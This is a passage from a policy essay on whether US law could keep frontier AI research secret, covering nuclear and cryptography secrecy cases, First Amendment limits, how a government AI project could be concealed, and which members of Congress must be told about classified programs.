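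The injunction did not bind other people interested in hydrogen bombs. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, described his own ideas about the design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. On September 16, the *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter in full. The government then dropped its case against *The Progressive*. The magazine's own account, *Wrestling with Leviathan*, also attributes that decision to a publication. Morland says that his own article and Hansen's letter both contained obvious errors.

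Middle Tennessee State University's article says the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit vacated the injunction, but the court's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (October 1, 1979) contains only the word "DISMISSED" and no reasoning. Either way, the court didn't decide whether the government can constitutionally stop a private person from publishing nuclear information that she worked out herself. *The Progressive* published the disputed article unaltered that November.

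The case therefore establishes little. A federal judge was willing to apply the born-secret rule to a journalist who had no clearance and no government contract. But his ruling binds no other court, and he made it at a preliminary stage, relying on written statements from experts whom nobody had cross-examined.

The case doesn't settle what a publisher must know to break the law, either. Zhang and Henderson think Warren took the editors' state of mind for granted, but he found that officials had told the editors on March 1 and 2 that publication would help foreign countries. An AI developer who had received no such warning would have a better defense.

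The government has been more cautious since its case against Morland in 1979. When the physicist Kenneth Ford wrote a history of the hydrogen bomb, the Energy Department asked him to make extensive changes. He published over its objections, and officials didn't try to stop him, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015). Publicity from the dispute helped make the book a bestseller in its subject. A lawsuit would have brought more publicity and might have confirmed which passages were accurate. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory had complained in 1979 that the Morland case did this.

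### The dispute over cryptography

Cryptography, the science of codes, resembles AI research more closely than bomb design does. Like AI, it is mostly mathematics and software and has both civilian and military uses. By the 1970s, academics were making cryptographic discoveries that the National Security Agency (NSA) would have preferred to keep secret.

In the spring of 1978 the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on two private inventions. One was an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the other was a voice scrambler by inventors in Seattle. Davida's university protested, and the press took up both cases. The government withdrew both orders within months, though no court required it to. The orders had drawn attention to the inventions, and it looked strange to threaten a professor with prison over work he had done openly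 at a public university.

The government's legal position was also weak. That May, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using export rules to stop private researchers from publishing cryptographic ideas would be an unconstitutional prior restraint.

The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but the authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. There was a precedent in the nuclear field. Quist describes a committee of scientists that began reviewing papers on nuclear fission in June 1940, before the United States entered the war. It sent sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers, on the understanding that journals would eventually publish them with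 their original dates so that the authors still got credit for being first. A voluntary system avoids most of the constitutional problem, but it can't stop a researcher who refuses to cooperate from publishing.

Courts took up the issue in the 1990s, in a dispute over export controls on encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and officials told him he needed a license to publish it. He argued that he could not freely teach the method, present it at conferences or post it online. A trial judge agreed that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech. In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for him 2–1, but the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The Commerce Department loosened its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing.

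Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had a similar dispute over encryption programs he wanted to post for his course on computers and the law. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges added that courts should consider what the code does when weighing the government's interest in regulating it. The Sixth Circuit did not strike down the export rules, which had changed by then, but sent the case back to the trial court.

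Bernstein's lawsuit probably contributed to the government's retreat, since continuing the case risked a worse defeat for the government. Commercial pressure may have mattered more, because American software companies were losing foreign sales to competitors that could offer strong encryption, and anyone abroad could already download it. In 1978, 1979 and 2000, officials backed down when secrecy had become embarrassing or useless, so the Supreme Court never had to rule. They might defend secrecy for much longer over an AI method that only one company had found.

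### Algorithms and model weights

Mark and Scher apply these cases to AI and conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, but not the model weights. Engineers write the algorithms in readable code, discuss and refine them, and learn many of them in graduate courses. The weights are trillions of numbers that work as instructions to a machine, and people don't discuss them individually. Mark and Scher therefore liken the weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer executes.

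In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit panel expressly left open whether object code is protected, since Bernstein's program, Snuffle, was in source code. Mark and Scher say the court refused to protect object code, so their comparison of weights to object code has less legal support than they suggest. Developers also sometimes publish weights so that other scientists can study them, which looks much like sharing research. But weights function without anyone reading them, and courts since *Bernstein* have considered how functional a piece of software is. Mark and Scher are probably right that weights would get less protection than algorithms, although a court might still give them some.

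If this is right, the government would have less legal power over training methods than over weights, although methods leak more easily. Officials might be able to stop a company from releasing its model but not stop its scientists from describing how they built it.

Mark and Scher add that courts might give commercial research less protection than academic research. This seems doubtful for a technical paper, because the weaker protection for commercial speech mainly applies to advertising.

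### Whether an AI secrecy law would survive

Mark and Scher call an order forbidding someone to publish AI research a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. Classifying the research would not be enough to justify such an order. The Pentagon Papers were classified, and the government still failed to block their publication. Officials would have to show in court that the particular paper threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

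Congress could instead require researchers to submit certain results for review before publication. Courts sometimes accept licensing systems that affect speech. Mark and Scher, writing about the release of models, list the safeguards courts look for: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A judge would probably be more suspicious of a system for approving scientific papers, and if the standards were classified, they could hardly count as clear.

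The government could also prosecute people after they publish. This would avoid the special presumption against prior restraints, but a law that singles out papers by subject still has to serve a compelling interest and restrict little more speech than that interest requires. A definition that covered much harmless work would probably fail that test, so the difficulty of defining secret AI research is both a practical and a constitutional problem.

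Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) in support of the government's side. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, accepting that such help could free a group's resources for violence. But the Court stressed that the ban did not cover independent speech, so the case would help the government much more against someone who tutored a foreign weapons program than against someone who posted a paper publicly.

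Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that there had been "no demonstration of AI destruction". The government could now offer stronger evidence, such as the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, instead of relying on speculation about what AI might do to computer networks. That would help it prove a compelling interest.

The government would find it harder to justify a prior restraint on a training method than on working attack code, because the harm has to come from the publication. Code that attacks an unrepaired flaw in hospital software could cause harm within hours, and a judge might well order a researcher to withhold it until the hospitals had fixed the flaw. A better training method causes harm only if somebody reads the paper, obtains the chips, trains a model and then misuses it, so the government would probably lose under Stewart's test. It might win under Warren's looser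 reading, because a cheaper training method could help a rival avoid blind alleys, much as Morland's article could have.

In recent rulings on AI and speech, judges have not had to decide whether the government may stop someone from publishing a training method. The August 2026 decision against the Pentagon for retaliating against Anthropic protects a company's right to argue with the government about AI, but it concerns opinions rather than technical information. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against a chatbot company, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

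### People who have signed secrecy agreements

All of these limits protect people who have made no promise to the government. Frank Snepp, by contrast, agreed when he joined the CIA in 1968 not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. In 1977 he published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still ruled against him six to three, without hearing oral argument, and let the government take his profits from the book. The justices treated the case largely as a breach of trust and dealt with the First Amendment in a footnote. The government did not have to show direct, immediate or irreparable harm.

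Morland and his editors turned down the security clearances that would have let them see the secret evidence in their case, because they would have had to sign agreements restricting what they could publish. Their lawyers accepted clearances and then couldn't tell them what they had learned.

Anyone who works on a classified AI project must first sign a nondisclosure agreement. A former employee can submit a manuscript for review and challenge any cuts in court, and appeals courts have said that agencies may not censor unclassified material. But she can't reveal classified facts just because the public would benefit from knowing them.

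A government might therefore not need a born-secret law to keep AI work secret. By one estimate, only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. If the government hired them, or gave their companies classified contracts, it could restrict what they said about their new work without meeting the Pentagon Papers test. Outside researchers could still publish their own discoveries, and reporters could print what they found out, but the people who knew the project's scale, capability and use would have agreed to give up most of their freedom to describe it.

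## How a government AI project could be hidden

Secrecy agreements could keep a project's staff quiet, but the project would still need chips, buildings, electricity and money. How well a government could hide these would depend partly on how it took control of the work.

### Routes to state control

A classified contract would change the AI company the least. The company would stay private, keep selling its ordinary models, and assign a team with security clearances to the government's work. Much of this arrangement already exists in AI companies' classified work for the Pentagon. A further contract to train a secret model might produce no visible change, but the company's executives, lawyers and some of its engineers would know about it.

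The government could instead direct a consortium, in which rival companies pool their researchers and chips under an official's command. Such close cooperation would normally risk breaking antitrust law, but the Defense Production Act gives companies a defense if they act under a government-approved voluntary agreement. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes a more coercive version, in which the president might use the same Act to make companies accept government contracts, and then take so much of the country's computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would have much the same effect as nationalization without a change of owner. She notes that lawyers dispute whether it is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

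A national laboratory is a third possibility. The Energy Department's laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore already have fences, cleared staff and supercomputers, so an AI project there could pass for an expansion of existing work. The main difficulty would be recruiting frontier researchers from companies that pay far more.

Finally, the government could take ownership of a company. President Truman tried this with the steel industry in 1952, to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. A president would therefore probably need a new law or a willing seller, and the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners whose property it takes. Taking over a company with thousands of employees and investors would reveal the project's existence on the first day. Afterwards, the government would have no customers or outside investors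 to inform, so it could hide the AI's capabilities and uses more thoroughly than it could under a contract.

In 2026, the Trump administration publicly opposed taking over the AI industry. In September, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A bipartisan Senate bill in October was also based on the assumption that the companies would stay private. It would have the Pentagon write new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The detailed arguments for a central project are slightly older and come mostly from people outside government, who think private companies can't protect the technology from China. Barnett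 and Scher favor an international halt, which would rule out a national race to build superintelligence first.

The administration's stated preference is weak evidence about what it would do in a crisis, given its February threat against Anthropic.

### Designs for a central project

The best-known design comes from *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had recently fired. In the chapter "The Project", he forecast that the American government would be running AI development by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. Aschenbrenner wanted extreme secrecy about weights and methods, but he could hardly have expected to hide the project's existence or rough scale,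 because Congress can't spend trillions of dollars unnoticed. He relied mainly on the existing chain of command and the Constitution's checks and balances for oversight, and trusted them more than a company's chief executive.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged it to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. The commission proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the highest priority for their supplies. It did not specify secrecy rules or oversight. Despite its name, the program was mostly a spending plan and could have been carried out in public.

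*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on a year of work and interviews with over 100 specialists. It proposes a new data center with security built in from the start, and calls for the project to be part of an active effort to disrupt similar projects abroad. The report withholds some details of its own design, replacing them with asterisks of random length so that readers can't guess what is missing.

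Harris and Harris acknowledge that their security demands conflict with oversight. Few people could have access to the information behind the project's major decisions, and the group in control would have to stay small. Yet they warn that a political appointee on a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history. Their remedies include checks set up in advance, an official who watches for loss of control over the AI, and protection for researchers who disagree with their managers. They also want overseers to talk directly to researchers, because officials have complained that companies' policy teams filter what they hear. They leave some of the hardest questions to the project's designers, such as how many people must approve a major decision and how the leaders would stay accountable to elected representatives.

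Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a central project should exist. She proposes that Congress create a board of technical experts with legal authority to stop the project from training a new model or expanding what a model may do. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever the project increased its computing by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous capability from an agreed list. The reports would go to the board, selected officials in the executive branch, an internal audit team and a separate risk-monitoring team. A researcher who objected to a decision could stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case.

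The board is the strongest safeguard in any of these designs because it could refuse permission, not just advise. But everyone receiving the reports would be inside the project or near the top of the government, so the system might catch a dangerous model without the public learning that the project existed. Anonymity would also be hard to protect in a small team, because colleagues could probably tell who raised an objection from its technical content.

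### How the Manhattan Project stayed hidden

People who want a secret AI project often cite the Manhattan Project, which was unusually large for a secret. By the end of 1945 it had cost about $1.9 billion (roughly $35 billion in today's money). It employed around 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, and several times that number over the whole war because turnover was high.

The Manhattan Project spent most of its money at two enormous industrial sites. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium, took about 63%, and the reactors and chemical plants at Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium, took another 21%. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, took only about 4%. A secret AI project might be similar, with most of the money going to data centers and the most valuable ideas coming from a much smaller group.

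The Army hid what the Manhattan Project's big sites were for, but it did not try to hide the sites themselves. It had to remove thousands of residents and build new towns, so the neighbors knew that something large was going on. It called the project the Manhattan Engineer District, which sounded like one of the Army's many regional construction offices. Mail for Los Alamos went to a post office box in Santa Fe. Most workers learned only how to do their own jobs, and many of the women who adjusted the controls on Oak Ridge's uranium separators found out what they had been making when they heard the news of Hiroshima.

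Officials hid the Manhattan Project's funding inside a much larger budget. President Roosevelt first used discretionary funds. The War Department then put the project's money under broad headings such as "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production", where members of Congress would expect to see large wartime sums. The project cost less than 1% of what the United States spent on the war.

This worked until the sums became too large to pass without help from Congress. On February 18, 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and the science administrator Vannevar Bush briefed three House leaders: Speaker Sam Rayburn, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. In June they briefed four senators. The seven helped get the money approved without explaining it to their colleagues. In May 1945, after a persistent congressman demanded a better justification for the spending, the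 Army took five members of the House Appropriations Committee to Oak Ridge.

Senator Harry Truman nearly found out about the Manhattan Project on his own. He led a committee that investigated waste in war production, and his staff began asking about the land and money going to Hanford. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him in June 1943 to stop, and Truman agreed. He did not receive a full briefing until April 25, 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president.

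The government managed the press mainly by asking for silence. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship sent editors and broadcasters a confidential request not to mention atomic energy, cyclotrons or a list of elements that included uranium. Compliance was voluntary, and most complied. The request was itself a risk because it revealed to thousands of journalists which subject was sensitive. Some stories still got through. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* described a forbidden city in New Mexico and named its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer. When the Army tested the first bomb in July 1945, people saw the flash more than a hundred miles away, and officials announced that an ammunition store had exploded.

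By the Army's count, security officers handled more than 1,500 cases in which someone had passed on classified project information without permission, and investigated about 100 suspected cases of espionage and 200 of sabotage. Even so, they missed the most damaging spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, arrived with the British scientific team, and the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was safe. Theodore Hall, a physicist still in his teens, approached the Soviets himself. Both men described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence before the Army tested it, and the Soviet Union exploded a close copy in 1949.

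Compartments did little to stop Fuchs and Hall from passing secrets to the Soviet Union because Los Alamos was less compartmented than the other sites. Oppenheimer had persuaded General Groves that scientists needed to discuss the whole problem to solve it. An AI project might face the same choice, since a researcher who can't see how a model was trained will struggle to improve it. The secrecy did keep the bomb hidden from the American public, most of Congress and Vice President Truman, even though Stalin's government knew about it.

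Secrecy could also attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

### Modern tools of concealment

Groves improvised much of his secrecy, whereas an official today could use an established system.

The strictest ordinary tool is the special access program, a classified program with tighter access rules than its secrecy level requires. Under Obama's order, only the heads of a few departments, such as Defense and Energy, or their deputies may create one. They must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that normal rules aren't enough. There are three kinds:

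- An acknowledged program is one whose existence the government admits while keeping its details secret.
- An unacknowledged program is one whose existence is itself secret. The Air Force first flew the F-117 stealth fighter in 1981 and didn't admit that it existed until November 1988, when it already had dozens of them.
- A waived program is an unacknowledged program that the Secretary of Defense has exempted from normal reporting to Congress, so that only a few senior members hear about it.

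Compartments divide secrets among people who already have security clearances. Intelligence agencies call the most sensitive material of this kind "sensitive compartmented information" and keep it in accredited rooms or buildings called SCIFs. An AI project could put chip purchases, training and operations in separate compartments. This would hide the model's use quite well, because an engineer can train a model without knowing which agency will run it or against whom. It would hide the model's capabilities less well, because anyone who works with a model soon finds out what it can do.

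A cover contract hides the government behind a private company with a plausible purpose. In the early 1970s the CIA paid for a huge ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, to lift a sunken Soviet submarine from the Pacific. The public story was that the billionaire Howard Hughes would mine minerals from the seabed. Reporters revealed the truth in early 1975, after the ship had recovered part of the submarine. The cover story for an AI project could be much more ordinary. A company could say it was building a data center for cloud customers, which would be true but incomplete.

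Officials hide classified spending in one of two ways. They can publish a sum and keep its purpose secret, or they can list the sum under another heading, as the War Department did. The government used the second method for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. It founded the office in 1961, hid its money largely in the Air Force's budget, and did not officially acknowledge the office until 1992. Journalists had named it long before then, but it operated for three decades without a public budget or an official address. Analysts who add up defense programs from public documents therefore get an incomplete total. The Congressional Research Service, for example, left classified funding out of its report on weapons spending for fiscal 2027.

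### The $46 billion request

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $46 billion for what Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* called a "sovereign AI arsenal". The figure is real, but the budget documents use slightly different names. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $46.0 billion for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure", in three parts:

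- $29.5 billion for equipment bought through the Secretary's office. This is the part that the department calls the AI Arsenal.
- $4.2 billion for equipment bought through the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs military networks.
- $12.3 billion for the same agency's operations and maintenance.

Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* reported that the $4.2 billion line had received no funding in the previous two years and that no agency was named. The document it examined doesn't name the agency, but the overview does.

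The department has disclosed quite a lot about the $29.5 billion. According to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026), the money would pay for fortified data centers at several sites, all accredited as SCIFs, and for their first chips and supercomputers. In DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, a Pentagon official called it "government-owned AI infrastructure" that would serve the whole federal government. The word "sovereign" is a little misleading, though, because some of the $46 billion would go to facilities that contractors own and operate, according to the overview.

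The documents don't name the sites or suppliers, or give the number of chips the department would buy. As a rough estimate, if the department spent half of the $29.5 billion on chips at the 2025 price of an H100, about $31,000, it could buy around 470,000. Newer chips are more powerful but cost more, so the real number would probably be lower, though still enough for frontier training. The overview mentions a "strategic training core", which suggests that the department wants to train models as well as run them, but it doesn't specify whether the department would build its own frontier model or adapt a company's.

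The overview also includes a much more secretive request for $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence". The public explanation is that the money would "accelerate disruptive capabilities", and the details are available only at a higher classification. Outsiders know the program exists and how much it would cost in its first year, but almost nothing about what it would do.

The department can also publish a purchase's price while withholding the supplier's name. The budget estimates list a March 2026 purchase of 11 items of radiation-defense equipment at $98,000 each, with both the contractor and its location marked "Classified". If the department listed AI chips this way, readers would know the scale of the purchase but not where the chips went.

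None of the $46 billion was available by mid-October 2026. The request is part of a $350 billion package that the administration wants Congress to pass through reconciliation, a special budget procedure outside the annual spending bills. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026), the House had passed a budget resolution allowing only $60 billion for defense, mostly for munitions and current conflicts, and the Senate had not acted. The arsenal was still a proposal, and it was fairly open. Its $46 billion is more than the Manhattan Project cost in today's money, but only about 3% of the Pentagon's $1.45 trillion request. A smaller sum for a secret project would be easy to miss in a budget of that size.

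### What each tool hides

The tools protect different facts, so a government would have to combine several tools to hide all four.

| Tool | Existence | Scale | Capability | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged special access program | Public | Partly hidden | Hidden | Hidden, apart from a general purpose |
| Unacknowledged program | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Waived program | Hidden, even from most of Congress | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
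| Compartments | Known to cleared insiders | Hidden from most insiders | Hidden from those who don't work with the model | Hidden from most of the builders |
| Cover contract | The site is visible, but the government's role is hidden | Often visible | Hidden | Disguised by a false or partial story |
| Published budget line with secret details | Public | The cost is public | Hidden | Hidden |
| Money under another heading | Hidden in the budget | Hidden in the budget | No direct effect | No direct effect |

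Physical evidence could undo some of these legal effects. An official can classify the existence of a data center, but satellites can still photograph the building, and its power company has to plan for the electricity it uses.

A project's scale would generally be harder to hide than it was in 1943. The Army largely controlled its supply chain then and could tell a manufacturer to keep quiet about a strange order. The most advanced AI chips come from a few commercial companies, and Harris and Harris point out that most of the manufacturing happens in Taiwan and that American data centers depend on key components from China. Foreign suppliers might therefore notice a very large secret order, and so might investors who wondered why the chips had not reached the usual customers. Buying through an existing cloud company would help hide the purchases, since a few extra orders would look like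 ordinary growth.

The researchers would also be hard to hide. Physicists disappeared from their universities during the war, but few outsiders were keeping track of them. Competitors, recruiters and journalists follow the leading AI researchers closely, and would notice if fifty of them changed jobs in the same month and stopped publishing. The government no longer has its wartime Office of Censorship. It could ask newspapers to hold a story, but it couldn't expect everyone with a social media account to keep quiet. A classified contract would attract less attention, because the researchers could keep their employer and their job titles.

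An AI model's capability would be easier to hide than an atomic bomb's. The first bomb test lit up the desert, whereas a test of an AI model produces a file of results. The project also wouldn't need unusual factories like those at Oak Ridge, since one data center looks much like another, and it might need far fewer people. Harris and Harris warn that once AI agents can do most of the research, a few people, or even one, could control a laboratory's most advanced work. Groves had to keep a secret among more than 100,000 workers, most of whom knew very little. An automated project might involve only a dozen people, though each of them could know nearly everything.

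## What a legislature could see

An American official who started a secret AI program would almost always have to tell someone in Congress. Around 170 members could be told, or as few as four, depending on which part of the government ran the program and how officials labeled it. Those members might not understand what they were told. Congress came closest to having both the information and the expertise in the decades after the Second World War, when it put a single committee in charge of all atomic matters.

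### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in the same 1946 Act that made atomic information secret. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five from each chamber could belong to the same party. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. In 1954 Congress extended that duty to the Defense Department for its atomic work and required every other agency to give the committee any information on atomic energy it requested.

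The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes the committee's other powers. Every atomic bill in either house went to it, and when the two houses disagreed, its members negotiated the compromise. From 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission had to submit certain plans to it, such as sharing Restricted Data with another country, and wait thirty days before acting. The committee's senators questioned nominees to the Commission. Its members also wrote the bills that authorized the Commission's construction projects and, after 1963, all of the Commission's activities. The committee had about twenty staff when most committees were limited to four professionals and six clerks, and it could borrow experts from the agencies it oversaw.

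The committee's members insisted on hearing about decisions before officials made them, so they could change the outcome. One scholar credited them with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, with nearly all of the civilian reactor program, and with saving the first nuclear submarine from admirals who opposed it.

The committee had a legal right to information but didn't always get it. Its members were fairly passive until late 1949. In the mid-1950s the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, withheld some information because he thought sharing it would compromise his confidential advice to President Eisenhower. Senator Clinton Anderson fought him over this for years. Strauss declined another term in 1958, and the committee approved his successor only after the successor promised to run the Commission the way the committee wanted.

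The rest of Congress learned much less. Stuart Symington had served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without finding out how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. The military also refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee which weapons were overseas. He joined the Joint Committee in 1971 largely to get answers. A White House file at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library records that many members of Congress felt inadequately informed about nuclear weapons, and that the Joint Committee backed a bill requiring it to send them an annual report.

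Critics thought the nuclear program had captured the committee. When Symington joined, he was shocked by how closely its staff worked with the Navy's nuclear-submarine program under Admiral Hyman Rickover. Craig Hosmer, another member, had complained in 1960 that nobody was sure which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the Commission. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". By then Congress had abolished the Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Other committees had begun taking over the Joint Committee's work, and Congress abolished the Joint Committee in August 1977.

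The committee's access and its capture were probably connected. Officials confide more readily in legislators who want their programs to grow, and the Joint Committee usually wanted them to grow faster than the Commission did. A committee that wanted to slow down an AI project could have the same legal rights and learn less. The wording of the law does not seem to explain the Joint Committee's power, because Congress reused the phrase "fully and currently informed" when it set up the present intelligence committees in the 1970s, and they have never had comparable power. Congress has also lost one of the old committee's tools, the legislative veto, which let Congress or one of its houses block an executive decision without passing a law. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1983.

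One part of the arrangement survives. A provision in Counsel Stack's *Information and assistance to Congressional committees* requires the Secretary of Energy to keep the ordinary committees that oversee the department "fully and currently informed" of its activities. Read literally, the provision would cover an AI project at Los Alamos, even one unrelated to nuclear weapons.

### Who has to hear about a secret program

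Congress now has separate rules for secret programs in different parts of the government. Under all of them, officials notify certain members before starting a program and often have to wait after giving notice.

| Where the program is | Who must hear about it first | Waiting period | What officials can waive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | The Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both houses | 30 days | Details in reports, which then go only to the committees' leaders |
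| NNSA, which runs the nuclear-weapons laboratories | The same committees | 30 days | Details in reports, and also the advance notice and the wait |
| An intelligence agency | The Intelligence and Appropriations committees, and the four party leaders in Congress | None, but notice must come before the program exists | Nothing |
| Another department with special access programs | Congressional leaders, the department's own committees, and the main government-oversight committee in each house | 30 days | Details in reports, but the same people still receive them |
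| Anywhere else, including a program set up at the president's direction | The four party leaders | 30 days, and no spending before a briefing | Nothing |

The Pentagon's rules matter most for AI because the Pentagon has the largest budget. According to a note in the U.S. Code, its duty to report annually on each special access program ended on December 31, 2021. Each report had to include a brief description of the program, the main milestones, the cost so far, and the expected cost over the next several years. For a new program, the Pentagon also had to justify the special secrecy and identify similar existing programs. The committees can still demand the same figures before they approve the money, and presumably do. But unless Congress has restored the duty elsewhere, the only firm requirements left are notice before a program starts and a warning before the Pentagon changes a program's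 classification or makes secrets about it public.

The Secretary of Defense can create a waived program by deciding that including certain information in a report would harm national security. He must then give that information, and his reasons for the waiver, to the chairman and the senior minority member of each defense committee. The law counts the defense subcommittees of the Appropriations committees separately, which makes six panels and at most twelve people. He cannot waive the thirty-day notice to the full committees, but the law doesn't specify what the notice must contain, so a bare statement that a new program exists might be enough.

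The NNSA can start a program with even less warning. Under the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs*, the agency's administrator may waive the requirements to give Congress advance notice and program details. The administrator must still inform the committees' leaders, but the law sets no deadline. An AI program at a weapons laboratory could be running before anyone in Congress heard of it, unless the Energy Department's general duty to keep its congressional committees informed required earlier notice.

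In 2022 Congress closed a gap that could have been the easiest way around these rules. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law* covers any similar secret program "established anywhere in the Federal Government" and has no waiver clause. It would probably apply to a secret AI program that a president ran from a White House office. But only the Speaker of the House, the Senate majority leader and the two minority leaders would have to be told about it, and they have less time to study a technical program than almost anyone else in Congress.

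Intelligence agencies have their own version of special access programs, called controlled access programs. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* bars an agency from creating one, or a new compartment inside one, before it notifies Congress. Since December 2024, an agency also can't spend intelligence money on a new program until it has given that notice. The Director of National Intelligence must brief Congress on every program at least twice a year. These rules are the most demanding, and an agency that split an AI project into many compartments would have to report each one.

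Congress has partly anticipated that officials might try to escape a rule by changing a program's label. An intelligence agency must normally give notice before moving a capability out of a controlled access program, although it can skip the notice in an urgent counterintelligence case or when a reorganization would interrupt access. The U.S. Code applies similar notice rules to the Pentagon's "alternative compensatory control measures", which limit access to a program without making it a special access program. Another clause, which PolicyRisk summarizes, bars the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence from cutting off the defense committees' access to classified programs that the committees could already see when the fiscal 2022 defense act became law.

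Intelligence agencies also have a general duty to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", but only as far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". Officials could easily describe a frontier AI project as one of those matters.

Covert action, in which the government tries to influence events abroad without revealing its role, has a narrower procedure. The president must normally report his written authorization, called a finding, to the intelligence committees before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the U.S. Code lets him tell only the "Gang of Eight", who are the four party leaders and the chairmen and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* traces the procedure to a 1980 law.

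Training a model in secret would not be covert action, but using it to sabotage a foreign power plant might be. A presidential finding has to name every agency that will fund the operation or take a significant part in it. It also has to state whether outsiders will take part, but contractors don't count as outsiders (Congressional Research Service, 2019). The eight members of Congress could therefore approve an operation without learning that an AI company's model would carry it out.

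All these rules apply to government programs and operations. If a company trains a model with its own money and lets officials use it before release, there may be no new program to report. The notice rules set no penalty for an official who ignores them, though spending money that Congress has barred could break other laws.

### Money and audits

Under the Constitution, the government can spend only money that Congress has appropriated, so a secret project needs at least some members to approve its funds. Congress can refuse the money, attach conditions to it, or release it in stages.

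In 2003, after a public outcry over privacy, Congress cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research project to search huge databases for signs of terrorist plots. But lawmakers let some of the work continue under a classified annex to the spending bill, and reporters later traced parts of that work to the NSA. Congress could act partly because the Pentagon had announced the project. If the whole project had been secret from the start, few members would have known about it.

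The budget is also a poorer guide to the scale of an AI project than it was for nuclear weapons. The government paid for nearly all of the atomic program, but private investors have paid for most frontier AI. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years, a small fraction of what it costs to build a series of frontier models. A legislator who saw only the contract's price might think the project was minor, even though it gave the government some of the most capable AI in the world.

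Congress has even less control over money it grants as a lump sum. The Pentagon's $46 billion request for AI infrastructure depends on a reconciliation bill, which usually contains fewer instructions on how to spend the money than an annual spending bill. If Congress granted the request that way, the Pentagon would have more freedom to choose what to build.

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has some staff cleared for highly classified work. Its access is good at the Pentagon and much weaker at intelligence agencies. The president can block it from suing for records about activities he has designated as foreign intelligence. The Congressional Research Service (2007) listed proposals, some of them already old, to clarify and widen the GAO's authority over these agencies, particularly the CIA. The GAO could therefore audit an Army AI project more easily than a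 CIA one, even if both used the same model.

### Hearing about a program and judging it

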